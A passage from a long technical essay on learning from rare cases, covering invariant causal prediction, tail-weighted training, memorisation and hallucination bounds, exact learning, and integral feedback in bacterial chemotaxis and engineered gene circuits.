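Finding the causes can be computationally hard even with enough environments to identify them. With 50 predictors, there are about 10¹⁵ subsets to test. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of predictors has the same non-zero regression weights in two environments, even when the learner knows all the covariances exactly. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every input. The problem remains hard when the two environments contain enough information to identify the causes. Ordinary least squares, by contrast, only requires solving a set of linear equations.

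This result concerns the hardest inputs, and others may be easier. Gu and colleagues propose a method that penalises a variable more heavily the more its inclusion makes predictions vary between environments. It can identify the causes with a manageable amount of computation if the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure. Zhang and colleagues use an optimiser that can find a provably best set of variables without checking every subset. In their simulations, a much faster search that adds or removes one variable at a time was about as accurate.

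### When a needed environment is rare

Suppose the sensor has a sensitivity of 1 on 99.9% of nights, and the remaining 0.1% of the data come from a greenhouse with a reversed sensor. Least squares on the pooled data gives the outside temperature a weight of 0.503 and the sensor 0.498. The average error is 0.503. The error in the greenhouse is about 3.5, but this adds only 0.0035 to the average. Ignoring the sensor would reduce the error in the greenhouse to 1 but raise the average to 1. The sensor's weight is zero only if half of the data come from the reversed sensor.

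Estimating the weights separately in each environment makes the problem obvious. With both predictors included, the sensor's weight is 0.5 in the ordinary data and −0.5 in the rare greenhouse. If 100 of 100,000 nights come from that greenhouse, its estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.05, so the two weights differ by about 20 standard errors. More nights from the rare greenhouse would improve this comparison, while more ordinary nights would barely help.

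Zhang and colleagues prove an error bound with the same dependence. With a small enough penalty on the number of predictors, the squared error in the estimated causal weights is at most a constant times

(s log p + log E) / n

where p is the number of predictors, s is the largest number the method may select, E is the number of environments and n is the number of observations in the smallest environment. Because this is only an upper bound, it doesn't rule out a method that depends less on the smallest environment.

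Their usual penalty for violating invariance nevertheless weights each pair of environments in proportion to the product of their sample sizes. Suppose two greenhouses with ordinary sensors each supply 49.95% of the data and the greenhouse with the reversed sensor supplies 0.1%. The pairs that include the reversed sensor then get only 0.4% of the total weight. The penalty strength must be about 125 for the method to drop the sensor, compared with 0.75 if all pairs had equal weight.

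Zhang and colleagues choose the penalty strength by leaving out each environment in turn and minimising the average error on the omitted one. Here, this would select a penalty too weak to exclude the sensor. Using the sensor halves the error on an omitted ordinary greenhouse. Leaving out the reversed greenhouse leaves two identical environments, so no penalty strength would make the method drop the sensor. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) also weights environments by their share of the data. Its method can work with a single environment, but only by replacing the missing comparisons with an extra assumption.

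The original formula for invariant risk minimisation gives every environment equal weight. In Kamath and colleagues' example, adding a third environment where the colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time would raise the average disagreement to 45%, and the practical version would select the invariant predictor. If environments were weighted by their share of the data and the third held 1% of it, the average would be 23%, and the method would select the misleading predictor.

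All these comparisons require data from the rare environment and labels showing which observations came from it. Merging the rare greenhouse with an ordinary one produces almost the same regression weights as ordinary greenhouses alone. Peters and colleagues point out that merging environments gives each test more data but can reduce the number of causes the method can identify.

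## What a finite sample can require about rare disturbances

A finite sample may contain no data at all from a rare environment. If n cases are independent and a disturbance has probability p, each case misses it with probability 1 − p, so the whole sample misses it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

When p is 1/n, this probability is about 37%. If frost comes one night in 1,000, a record of 1,000 nights has a 37% chance of containing no frost. The one-burner heater performs perfectly on such a record, whether the success condition uses the average, the tail or the maximum. The record must cover about 3,000 nights to have a 95% chance of including a frost. Clustering makes a frost-free record more likely. If frosts come in ten-night spells, with one spell every 10,000 nights on average, a 1,000-night record contains no frost about 90% of the time.

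A sample can force a system to handle a rare disturbance only if the sample includes that disturbance, or if some assumption links the disturbance to cases in the sample.

### What a record without failures shows

Suppose a heater protects the crop for n nights in a row. A heater with failure rate p would do this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, and the 99% bound is about 4.6/n. Medical researchers use the 3/n bound, called the "rule of three", when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and warns that seeing no harm does not show that a treatment is harmless.

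After 1,000 nights without a failure, the bound is 0.003, three times the one-burner heater's true failure rate. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million nights takes about 3 million nights without a failure. The bound never reaches zero, so trials alone cannot establish a worst-case condition. The bound also applies only to the conditions of the trials.

A system usually faces many kinds of rare disturbance, and their combined probability can be large even if each is negligible. The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds that don't appear in a sample. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. If a maintenance log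 lists 1,000 faults and 60 kinds appear exactly once, the next fault has about a 6% chance of being of a new kind.

This works because each fault in the log can be treated as a new one and compared with the other 999. Its kind is missing from those 999 exactly when it appears only once in the log. The fraction of the 1,000 faults for which this happens is therefore the share seen once, and it estimates how often a new fault would be of a kind not yet seen.

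According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate is about 0.61/n, which for 1,000 faults means a root-mean-square error of roughly 2.5 percentage points. The estimate is much less useful for a single rare disturbance. Suppose the probability of frost is 0.001 each night. If a 1,000-night record contains no frost, the estimate is 0 although the missing mass is 0.001. If frost appears once, the estimate is 0.001 although nothing is missing. The estimate also doesn't identify the unseen cases or measure how much damage they would do.

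### Weighting the rare cases that are present

Tail-weighted training minimises the average of the worst fraction τ of the losses in the sample. At τ = 1%, the one-burner heater's true tail-weighted loss is 0.1, but the estimate from a record of 1,000 nights is 0 with probability 37%, 0.1 with probability 37%, and 0.2 or more otherwise. The estimate is 0 when the record has no frost, because every loss is then zero and so is any weighted average of them. To estimate the tail-weighted loss to within about 10%, a grower needs around 100 frosts, which takes about 100,000 nights to record.

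Weighting the tail thus magnifies sampling errors as well as losses. *Gen-DFL* (2025) derives an error bound for tail-weighted learning that is proportional to 1/(τ√n), where τ is the tail fraction and n is the sample size. Keeping the bound constant as τ falls from 100% to 1% therefore takes 10,000 times as much data. The actual error need not grow this fast. In the experiments of *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026), the bound rose as the tail fraction shrank, but the measured gap between training and test performance did not rise consistently. A few extreme losses can also make the result unstable. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* proposes truncating them, which protects against corrupted data but also limits how much a real disaster counts.

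Developers who know which groups are rare can weight whole groups instead. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group, which equals the highest weighted average of the groups' losses over all choices of weights, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains. A group's size no longer matters, but the method needs at least some examples from it. *ProME* (2026) points out that Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example, which can be too expensive for large datasets.

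Large networks can easily memorise small groups. In a lung-scan dataset described in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), only five training scans came from women with squamous cell carcinoma. A large network can fit those five scans without learning anything that helps it classify another. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise notes that a low training loss on a minority group does not guarantee accuracy on new members of that group.

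Weights can also stop having any effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early in training, but that this influence fades if the network can classify every training example correctly. A rule with zero loss on every example minimises every weighted average of the losses. The usual training loss for classifiers never quite reaches zero, but theorists have proved a similar result for some models. According to the summary in *Importance Tempering* (2022), training these models converges to the classifier with the widest gap between classes, whatever the weights. Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large parameters restores some of the weights' influence.

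Samples in reinforcement learning can also omit rare cases. In one common method, a language model makes several attempts at a problem, and training reinforces the successful ones. If the model finds a certain correct solution on 1% of attempts, a batch of 16 attempts omits it 85% of the time. *F-GRPO* (2026) observes that correct behaviour outside the batch is not directly reinforced and changes only as a side effect of the update. Its proposed method gives less weight to problems the model already solves often, but this helps only when a rare success has appeared in the batch.

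### How much weight a rare case needs

A rare case can be in the sample and still not be worth handling. Suppose that handling it reduces the loss by b when it occurs and raises the loss by c in every other case. With extra weight w on the rare case, handling it lowers the weighted average only if

w × p × b > (1 − p) × c

If the second burner costs 0.01 a night, on a scale where losing the crop counts as 1, then b is 0.99 and c is 0.01. Frost must be weighted by about 10 before the burner is worth buying. A tail-weighted condition also favors the burner when τ is below 10%. For the grower who must set the heat at dusk, the high setting ruins the crop on every ordinary night, so b and c are both 1 and frost must be weighted by 999. The weight at which a rare case matters therefore depends on how much that case conflicts with the common ones.

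Handling rare cases can take up memory in a neural network. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. In one experiment with a 70-million-parameter model, 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the training text, so each was less than a millionth of it. The model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. It began to learn them when their combined share rose above 30%.

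The explanation is that a model of limited capacity should store whatever reduces its average loss most. One bit of storage spent on a fact with frequency f lowers the expected loss by f bits. The same bit could improve the model's predictions of web text, and the value of doing so falls as the model grows. If the loss on web text decreases as M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity, a fact is worth storing only when its frequency exceeds a threshold proportional to

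1/M^(α+1)

Gu, Lyu and colleagues estimated α as 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152, so a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. The theory also suggests that removing some facts from the training text can help a model learn more of them overall. When Wikipedia biographies made up 10% of the training text, discarding half of them and repeating the rest more often made the model learn four times as many facts, although it could not learn those in the discarded biographies.

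### When average accuracy requires fitting single examples

Ignoring rare cases is optimal when capacity is limited, but a learner with enough capacity can lose a lot of average accuracy by doing so. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proves the second claim for long-tailed data, in which many kinds of case are each rare but together common. In this setting, the learner labels cases without knowing how frequent each kind is, and cannot work out the label of one kind from the others.

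In one of Feldman's examples, half of all probability belongs to 500 kinds of case with a probability of 1/1,000 each, and the other half to 500,000 kinds with a probability of one in a million each. A sample of 1,000 contains on average 184 kinds from the first set that appear exactly once, and about 500 such kinds from the second. Remembering the label of a kind from the first set raises future accuracy noticeably, while remembering one from the second barely helps. The learner can't tell them apart after seeing each kind only once, so it has to remember them all. If there are two possible labels and the learner guesses instead, its error rises by about 9 percentage points.

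Feldman's general theorem states that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + f₁ × (expected number of single examples that the learner gets wrong)

Here f₁ is the average true frequency of a kind that appears once in the sample. In a Zipf distribution, the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, f₁ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of examples are the only one of their kind in the sample. A learner that picks randomly among ten labels for these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the minimum.

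This necessity theorem has an average-case condition. It requires a learner to fit rare cases because there are so many of them, but it requires very little for any one of them. The theorem also depends on the tail containing kinds with a frequency near 1/n. If every rare kind is much rarer than that, Feldman shows that ignoring all the single examples adds almost nothing to the error, even if they are a large share of the sample. A near-optimal learner can still be inaccurate. In the example with two sets of kinds, about 68% of future cases belong to kinds that the sample missed, so even the best learner is wrong about a third of the time.

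There is some evidence that real data behave this way. Learning algorithms with strong privacy guarantees cannot memorise individual labels. In a comparison cited by Feldman, such an algorithm reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, against 92.8% without the privacy constraint. Feldman and Zhang later found that removing memorised examples from image datasets significantly reduced test accuracy. However, it is unclear how far such theorems apply to typical datasets, according to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*.

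### Errors on facts that appear once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the Good–Turing idea in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to show how often a language model must state falsehoods after its first stage of training, in which it learns only to imitate text. They consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where knowing one person's answer does not help with another's. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text estimates the probability that a question concerns a fact the text never gave. A model that imitates the text will answer such questions about as often as people do, but it can only guess.

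With N training examples, the theorem states that, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration. A model has δ = 0 if the statements it considers probable make up the same share of its own output as of the training text. If N is 100 million, s is 20% and δ is 0, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm whose error rate is close to this bound, so the bound cannot be made much stronger.

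In simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the error rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the error rate in some cases, but made the model less calibrated. The extra weight adds no missing facts, so it can reduce errors only by shifting the model's output towards statements already in the training data.

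A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and declines to answer anything else. It never states a falsehood, whatever the input, so it meets a worst-case condition without knowing any rare facts. A regulator can abstain like this only if doing nothing is safe, which isn't the case for a greenhouse in a frost.

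### The case for exact learning

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that general intelligence needs more than good average performance, because sound deduction allows no errors and nobody knows in advance which problems a general-purpose system will meet. They therefore propose exact learning as the goal. It requires the lowest possible loss on every valid input, which for a problem with a definite answer means always being right.

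Their main theorem shows why random samples may not be enough. Let γ be the smallest probability, over all pairs of rules in the class the learner considers possible, that the two rules disagree on a random input. With fewer than 1/(2γ) examples, every learner has at least a 25% chance of failing to identify the correct rule, for at least one rule in the class. This is because a sample cannot distinguish two rules if it contains no input on which they disagree.

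Suppose a learner must decide whether the first of two 20-bit numbers is at least as large as the second. A rival rule checks whether the first is strictly larger. The rules differ only on ties, which make up about one in a million pairs if the numbers are random. A learner that adopts the strict rule is therefore wrong on every tie, but its average error is only about one in a million. By the theorem, choosing between the rules reliably takes more than 500,000 examples, even though the training distribution covers every possible input.

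György and colleagues prove that many standard learners cannot prefer the right rule from the start. Swapping the two numbers and reversing the labels turns "at least as large" into "strictly larger", so a learner that treats all input positions alike and both labels alike has no basis for preferring one rule to the other. An ordinary fully connected network trained by gradient descent is such a learner if its last layer starts from suitably symmetric random values.

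Selected examples can do far better than random ones. For one type of linear classifier, György and colleagues prove that at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples are enough to teach any target rule on d input bits. For a pair of 20-bit numbers, d is 40, so at most 82 examples are enough. But the teacher must already know the rule, and the right examples depend on the learner.

The theorem supports part of their argument by showing that low average error does not imply correctness everywhere, but it does not show that general intelligence requires correctness everywhere. Their evidence of failures in simple reasoning comes from models released by mid-2025, and they acknowledge that newer models often fix the reported problems. They also discuss systems that search for a formal proof and check it. If a learned component in such a system fails, the search may slow down, but the checker still prevents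 the system from accepting a false proof. The checker does not catch mistakes in translating the original question into formal language.

### How a restricted class reaches unseen cases

The same quantity γ also gives a condition under which average success implies success everywhere. Suppose the correct rule and the learner's rule both belong to a class in which any two different rules disagree with probability at least γ. If the learner's average error is below γ, its rule must be the correct one, so it makes no errors, even on inputs that never appeared in training. For the one-burner and two-burner heaters, γ is the probability of frost.

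At the other extreme, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so they disagree with probability one at a point drawn at random from a continuous range. Any d + 1 exact values therefore determine the polynomial. The spanning argument for linear regulators works similarly.

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, extend this kind of result to neural networks with smooth activation functions. They choose a network at random from all those that fit the training data exactly. With probability one, its expected error is exactly zero once the number of examples reaches

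(number of parameters) − (dimension of the set of correct parameter settings) + 1

Each new example adds an equation that the parameters must satisfy. This removes at least one dimension from the set of parameter settings that fit, until almost all the remaining settings are correct. The theorem assumes noiseless data, at least one exactly correct setting of the network, and inputs that have a probability density. The density can be very low for some inputs, because the common inputs already determine the function.

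Suppose the greenhouse's heating requirement is a linear function of the outside temperature. If it is 2 kW at 10°C and 3 kW at 5°C, it must be 6 kW at −10°C. Two mild nights are then enough to choose a heater for a hard frost. Measurement errors of 0.1 kW in opposite directions on the two nights would change the prediction by 0.7 kW. A more serious problem is that the requirement may not be linear. If ice jams a vent open below 0°C, the greenhouse might need 9 kW at −10°C. The straight line would still fit every mild night exactly, so no reweighting of those nights could reveal the mistake.

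The step from the sample to every case thus comes from the class assumption, and low loss on the sample doesn't justify that assumption.

### Testing the assumption on neural networks

Large networks can represent many functions that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere, so the training process determines which one a network learns. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied which function networks learn when training leaves out part of the input space. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of the variables, and the degree of a product is the number of variables in it. For several simple types of network, they proved that training leads to the function that fits the data with as little weight as possible on high-degree products. Experiments with one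 type of transformer, the architecture behind most language models, showed the same tendency.

This preference acts like a class assumption, and it can be wrong. In one example, a network learns the majority vote of three voters, but voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. The true function is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

and the lowest-degree function that fits the data is

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

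The two functions agree on every training case but differ when voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 and voter 3 votes 1. In that case the majority is −1 and the second function gives 1.

A disturbance that never occurs in training has a similar effect. If a variable always equals 1 in training, replacing it with 1 fits the data just as well and lowers the degree. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the lowest-degree fit never depends on such a variable, so the fit must be wrong on some inputs if the correct function does depend on it. A network that prefers the lowest-degree fit and trained only on frost-free nights would ignore a frost sensor. However, Abbe and colleagues found that this preference weakens with very large learning rates and in some other architectures, and *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization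 on the Unseen* (2024) shows that it can break down when inputs can take more than two values.

A designer who knows something about the problem can replace the network's preference with a better assumption. For example, reversing all three votes always reverses the majority. If a network is constrained to have this symmetry, its answer when voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 must be the opposite of its answer when all three votes are reversed. The training data include those reversed cases, so the network gets the missing ones right. But if the voting scheme gave 1 whenever voters 1 and 2 both voted −1, and followed the majority otherwise, the training data would be identical and the same constraint would make the network wrong in every missing case.

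## Measurements of adaptation in living cells

Experiments on living cells also test only a few disturbances. Biologists measure each response with some error and check whether the cell returns to its old state. In the best-studied natural and engineered examples, cells adapt to within several per cent over a limited range. This doesn't meet the theorems' condition of exact adaptation, so evidence that a cell contains an integrator has to include known biochemistry as well as behaviour.

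### Chemotaxis with altered protein levels

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by tumbles, which turn it in a new direction. Its receptors control the kinase CheA, an enzyme that activates a messenger protein, CheY, which makes tumbling more likely. An attractant lowers the receptors' activity, so the cell tumbles less. Two other enzymes slowly reverse this effect. CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and CheB removes methyl groups from active receptors. In simplified form, if m is the level of methylation and A is the receptors' activity,

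dm/dt = r − bA

where r and b depend on the amounts of CheR and CheB. In the steady state A = r/b, whatever the attractant concentration, so m acts as an integrator. Changing the amount of either enzyme should move the set-point without affecting how exactly the cell returns to it.

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested this in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* by changing the amounts of the proteins. They added a saturating dose of the attractant aspartate (1 mM) and tracked swimming cells by video. They measured precision as the tumbling frequency without aspartate divided by the frequency after adaptation to it, so a value of 1 means exact adaptation.

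| Change to the cell | Tumbles per second without aspartate | Adaptation time (minutes) | Precision (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| CheB at 0.4 times the normal level | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
| CheB at 12 times the normal level | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| No CheZ, which deactivates CheY | 1.6 | 10 | 1.1 ± 0.14 |
| Two receptors and four Che proteins at 5 times the normal level | 0.30 | 3 | 1.04 ± 0.07 |

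They also varied CheR about 100-fold. As CheR rose from roughly 0.4 to 6 times its normal level, the adaptation time fell from 23 minutes to about 1 minute and the tumbling frequency increased about threefold, but adaptation remained exact within experimental error. The bacteria thus adapt to aspartate at any of these protein levels, but not to a change in protein level itself, which permanently shifts the tumbling frequency.

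Each precision value comes from three repeats, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.14. A lasting offset of several per cent could therefore go unnoticed.

### Other attractants and higher concentrations

Later experiments suggest that aspartate is unusual. In *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) attached fluorescent labels to CheY and CheZ, whose binding to each other reveals the kinase's activity. They exposed cells to step increases in each of eight attractants and measured what fraction of the activity the cells recovered. For every attractant, precision fell as the stimulus grew stronger. Precision was somewhat higher for aspartate and MeAsp, a version of aspartate that cells cannot digest, than for the others. They conclude that high precision is the exception.

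Studies disagree on whether cells adapt precisely to serine. Alon and colleagues reported precise adaptation to 1 mM serine, but noted that an earlier study in a different buffer had found a lower tumbling frequency. Wong-Ng, Melbinger and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races*, used the same strain and found that run times stayed constant over a more than thousandfold range of aspartate concentrations. In serine, however, run times rose to 2.1 times their normal length at 3 mM.

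A shortage of methylation sites probably explains the loss of precision. Each receptor has only four or five sites, and CheR works more slowly as free sites run out. If this reduces r by 20%, the activity settles 20% too low. Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues (2010) reached this explanation in *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis* by modelling cells with a single type of receptor, which lost measurable precision at only 10 μM of MeAsp. Neumann and colleagues supported it with cells that lack CheB, whose receptors are close to the maximum level of modification. Normal cells failed to adapt at largely the same concentrations that inhibited even these receptors, although precision began to fall at lower concentrations. Precision is above 80% for many relevant signals in the micromolar range, according to Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) in *Limits of feedback control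 in bacterial chemotaxis*.

Even a perfect integrator would fail to remove the effect of some signals. *E. coli* responds roughly to the logarithm of concentration, so an exponentially rising concentration acts as a steady ramp. In the model of Dufour and colleagues, the variable F that determines receptor activity obeys

dF/dt = −(F − F₀)/τ + f

where F₀ is its resting value, τ is the adaptation time and f is proportional to the ramp's slope. F therefore settles at F₀ + τf and stays there while the ramp continues. The internal model principle predicts such an offset, because a single integrator reproduces constants but not ramps. The offset also makes the cell tumble less while conditions are improving.

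### An engineered integrator

In an engineered circuit, biologists know the wiring in advance and can remove the feedback for comparison. Aoki and colleagues built the antithetic motif in *E. coli* from two *Bacillus subtilis* proteins, SigW and RsiW. SigW is a sigma factor, which switches on particular genes. RsiW is an anti-sigma factor, which binds SigW and keeps it inactive, so the two effectively annihilate each other. SigW switches on the gene for the regulated protein, AraC, and AraC switches on the gene for RsiW. If AraC falls, the cell makes less RsiW, which leaves more SigW free to restore AraC. Two added chemicals adjust the set-point. HSL increases the production of SigW, and the sugar arabinose increases AraC's activity.

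The lasting disturbance was a protease, an enzyme that breaks down proteins. The researchers tagged AraC and a green fluorescent protein so that the protease would attack both. They measured fluorescence as a proxy for AraC. This works only if the protease removes the two proteins at similar rates. With the same tag on both, AraC disappeared faster, so they gave AraC a weaker tag.

For several settings of the two chemicals, mean fluorescence in the closed loop hardly changed after nine hours with the protease. In the open loop, which lacks the RsiW gene, it fell by more than 40% in most conditions. Adaptation held over roughly a threefold range of outputs. At higher settings the closed loop also developed an error, but it was always smaller than the open loop's. Fluorescence tended to vary more from cell to cell in the closed loop, as theory predicts for this motif.

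In a second experiment, Aoki and colleagues used the circuit to control growth. They replaced the fluorescent protein with an enzyme that makes methionine, in a strain that lacked its own copy, and grew the cells without methionine. When the temperature fell from 37°C to 30°C, the closed-loop cells maintained their growth rate while the open-loop cells slowed significantly. Temperature also affects the controller's reactions, but the set-point depends on the ratio of SigW production to RsiW production, so it stays the same if temperature changes both rates by the same factor. The researchers tested the temperature change at only one set-point.

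Mallozzi, Fusco and colleagues (2024) extended these results to human cells in *A Biomolecular Circuit for Automatic Gene Regulation in Mammalian Cells with CRISPR*. Their annihilating pair was a gene-activating version of the CRISPR protein Cas9 and a protein that inhibits it. When they made the regulated protein less stable, the circuit's output stayed constant, whereas the open-loop circuit's output fell.

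Salzano, Shannon and colleagues (*In Vivo Multicellular Feedback Control in Synthetic Microbial Consortia*, 2025) split the feedback loop between two strains of *E. coli* that communicate through diffusing molecules. One strain contains the sigma and anti-sigma factors, and the other makes the regulated fluorescent protein. Regulation remained robust when the proportions of the two strains changed. At two of the lower settings, closing the loop reduced the relative variation between repeated experiments five- and sixfold, but at higher settings the open loop varied less.

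### Why real cells miss the exact set-point

Dilution causes a leak in growing cells, and genes also have a maximum rate of production. This maximum helps to explain the narrow output range in Aoki and colleagues' experiment. If the protease reduces the open loop's output by 40%, it increases the loss rate per molecule by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. To hold the same level, the closed loop must make AraC about 1.67 times as fast, which is impossible if production was already above 60% of its maximum. Without the protease, the same circuit can reach higher set-points, as the researchers observed.

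Saturation also increases the error caused by dilution. Suppose the production rate is proportional to z/(K + z), where z is the amount of free SigW and K is a constant. Production reaches 50% of its maximum at z = K and 90% at z = 9K. At 90%, the cell loses nine times as much free SigW to dilution as at 50%, and the error grows accordingly. Aoki and colleagues put two copies of the AraC gene in their circuit to reduce saturation. In their simulations, the error was below 5% for some ranges of parameters at growth rates typical of bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells.

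Mallozzi and colleagues saw an apparent case of saturation in human cells. They varied the amount of DNA that encodes the regulated protein, and the closed loop compensated at most of the ratios they tried. The loop failed when they halved the DNA. They attribute this failure to the cells needing a higher rate of transcription than the maximum.

A designer may add a leak deliberately. Salzano and colleagues attached degradation tags to both controller proteins because the proteins were accumulating too much. In their simulations, the tags let the system work over a broader range of conditions but made the integration inexact.

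The self-copying controller described earlier avoids the leak. If dilution removes Z at rate δ per molecule, then dZ/dt = Z(k₁X − k₂ − δ), so X settles at (k₂ + δ)/k₁. The set-point changes with the growth rate, but the controller still adapts exactly to other disturbances. Zand, Anastassov and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Multi-Layer Autocatalytic Feedback Enables Integral Control Amidst Resource Competition and Across Scales* that controllers of this type are robust to dilution, but warn that competition for the cell's resources often makes them less effective.

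### What near-perfect adaptation implies about structure

Strong feedback can keep the error small without an integrator in cells, as it can in linear regulators. Suppose a cell's production of X is proportional to X⁻⁹, so a 1% fall in X raises production by about 9%. A disturbance that would lower X by 40% without feedback then lowers it by only 5%, since 0.6 to the power of one tenth is 0.95. An experiment with a measurement error of 5% could not distinguish this cell from one with an exact integrator. The evidence that Aoki and colleagues' circuit contains an integrator is that they built it with one.

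Near-perfect adaptation can be more informative when the possible networks are limited. *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* describes the 2009 computer search of three-protein networks, which have 19,683 possible wiring diagrams. The search tested 10,000 sets of parameters for each one simulated. A network counted as adapting if it responded clearly to a change in input and then returned close to its old output, with a relative error less than a tenth of the relative change in input. Only 395 diagrams adapted robustly, all using the feedback loops or parallel routes described earlier. An approximate criterion therefore excluded about 98% of the diagrams, but only among three-protein networks with one standard form of enzyme kinetics.

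A return to the old output doesn't show which of these two designs a cell uses. Researchers have proposed parallel routes as the mechanism in systems as varied as insulin release and white blood cell movement, according to *Cumulative dose responses for adapting biological systems*.

In chemotaxis, CheA activates CheB, and many researchers had thought this feedback loop was responsible for exact adaptation. Alon and colleagues replaced CheB with a version that CheA cannot activate, and the cells still adapted, with a precision of 0.90 ± 0.13. This suggests that exact adaptation depends on the other feedback, in which CheB acts only on active receptors. The case for integral feedback therefore rests on the known actions of CheR and CheB together with the measured precision.

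### The unknown conditions of evolution

The adaptation theorems assume a system that adapts, so they don't explain why bacteria evolved to adapt. *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response* offers a worst-case explanation: the measured response gives the highest guaranteed uptake of attractant, whatever the attractant's distribution in space and time. This doesn't show that evolution selected for worst-case performance, because a strategy that is optimal in the worst case can also be optimal on average if difficult environments are common enough. Nobody knows how often ancestral bacteria met each kind of environment.

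In simulations by Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2017), reported in *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, a different strategy was as effective as that of *E. coli* where nutrients were patchy but changed slowly. The simulated bacteria compared the current concentration with a long-term average, stayed put if the current level was higher and swam away if it was lower.

Exact adaptation may slow bacteria down. Wong-Ng and colleagues compared how fast *E. coli* advanced along channels with equal gradients of aspartate and serine, and the bacteria were faster in serine, to which they adapt poorly. Adding a constant background of serine to the aspartate gradient disrupted adaptation to aspartate and made them faster. In Neumann and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, the precision of adaptation had little effect on speed unless it fell below about 60%, though less precise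 cells spread out more around the point of highest concentration. Neumann and colleagues suggest that poor adaptation to serine and cysteine could be useful, because both slow the growth of *E. coli* in minimal medium above 0.1 mM.

In *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network with reduced number*, Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025) deleted the CheR gene, which is needed for normal adaptation. They then selected the bacteria for spreading through soft agar over 30 rounds of up to 16 hours. The evolved strains spread up to about half as far as the original wild type, or about 30% as far as a wild type evolved under similar conditions. One evolved strain, studied in detail, could also follow gradients in liquid, apparently without short-term adaptation. Strains without CheA, CheY or the receptors never recovered. Selection for spreading therefore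 favoured gradient-following even without the adaptation that the theorems take as their starting point, although the bacteria that could adapt spread further.

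## Experiments on the order in which networks learn common and rare skills

Researchers who train a neural network can choose how often each kind of case occurs and then watch when the network learns to handle it. A "skill" here is whatever the network needs for one kind of case. Networks trained on average loss usually learn common skills first. With a limited budget of steps, examples and parameters, training forces a network to learn skills above some frequency, but not rarer ones. A larger budget lowers this cut-off, and a different training algorithm can too.

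### Why rare skills take longer

Each kind of case counts towards the average loss in proportion to its frequency p, so the gradient that teaches a skill is proportional to p as well. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a model that has a separate parameter w for each kind of case and a loss of ½w². A step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies w by 1 − ηp, so after t steps

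w(t) = (1 − ηp)^t × w(0)

With a step size η of 1, a skill with p = 0.1 loses 99% of its error in about 44 steps, while a skill with p = 0.001 takes about 4,600, roughly 100 times as many. If frost has a probability of 0.001 and training stops after 460 steps, 63% of the error on frosty nights remains. A larger step size helps only until η exceeds 2/p for the most common skill. Beyond that, each step overshoots by more than the error it corrects, and training diverges.

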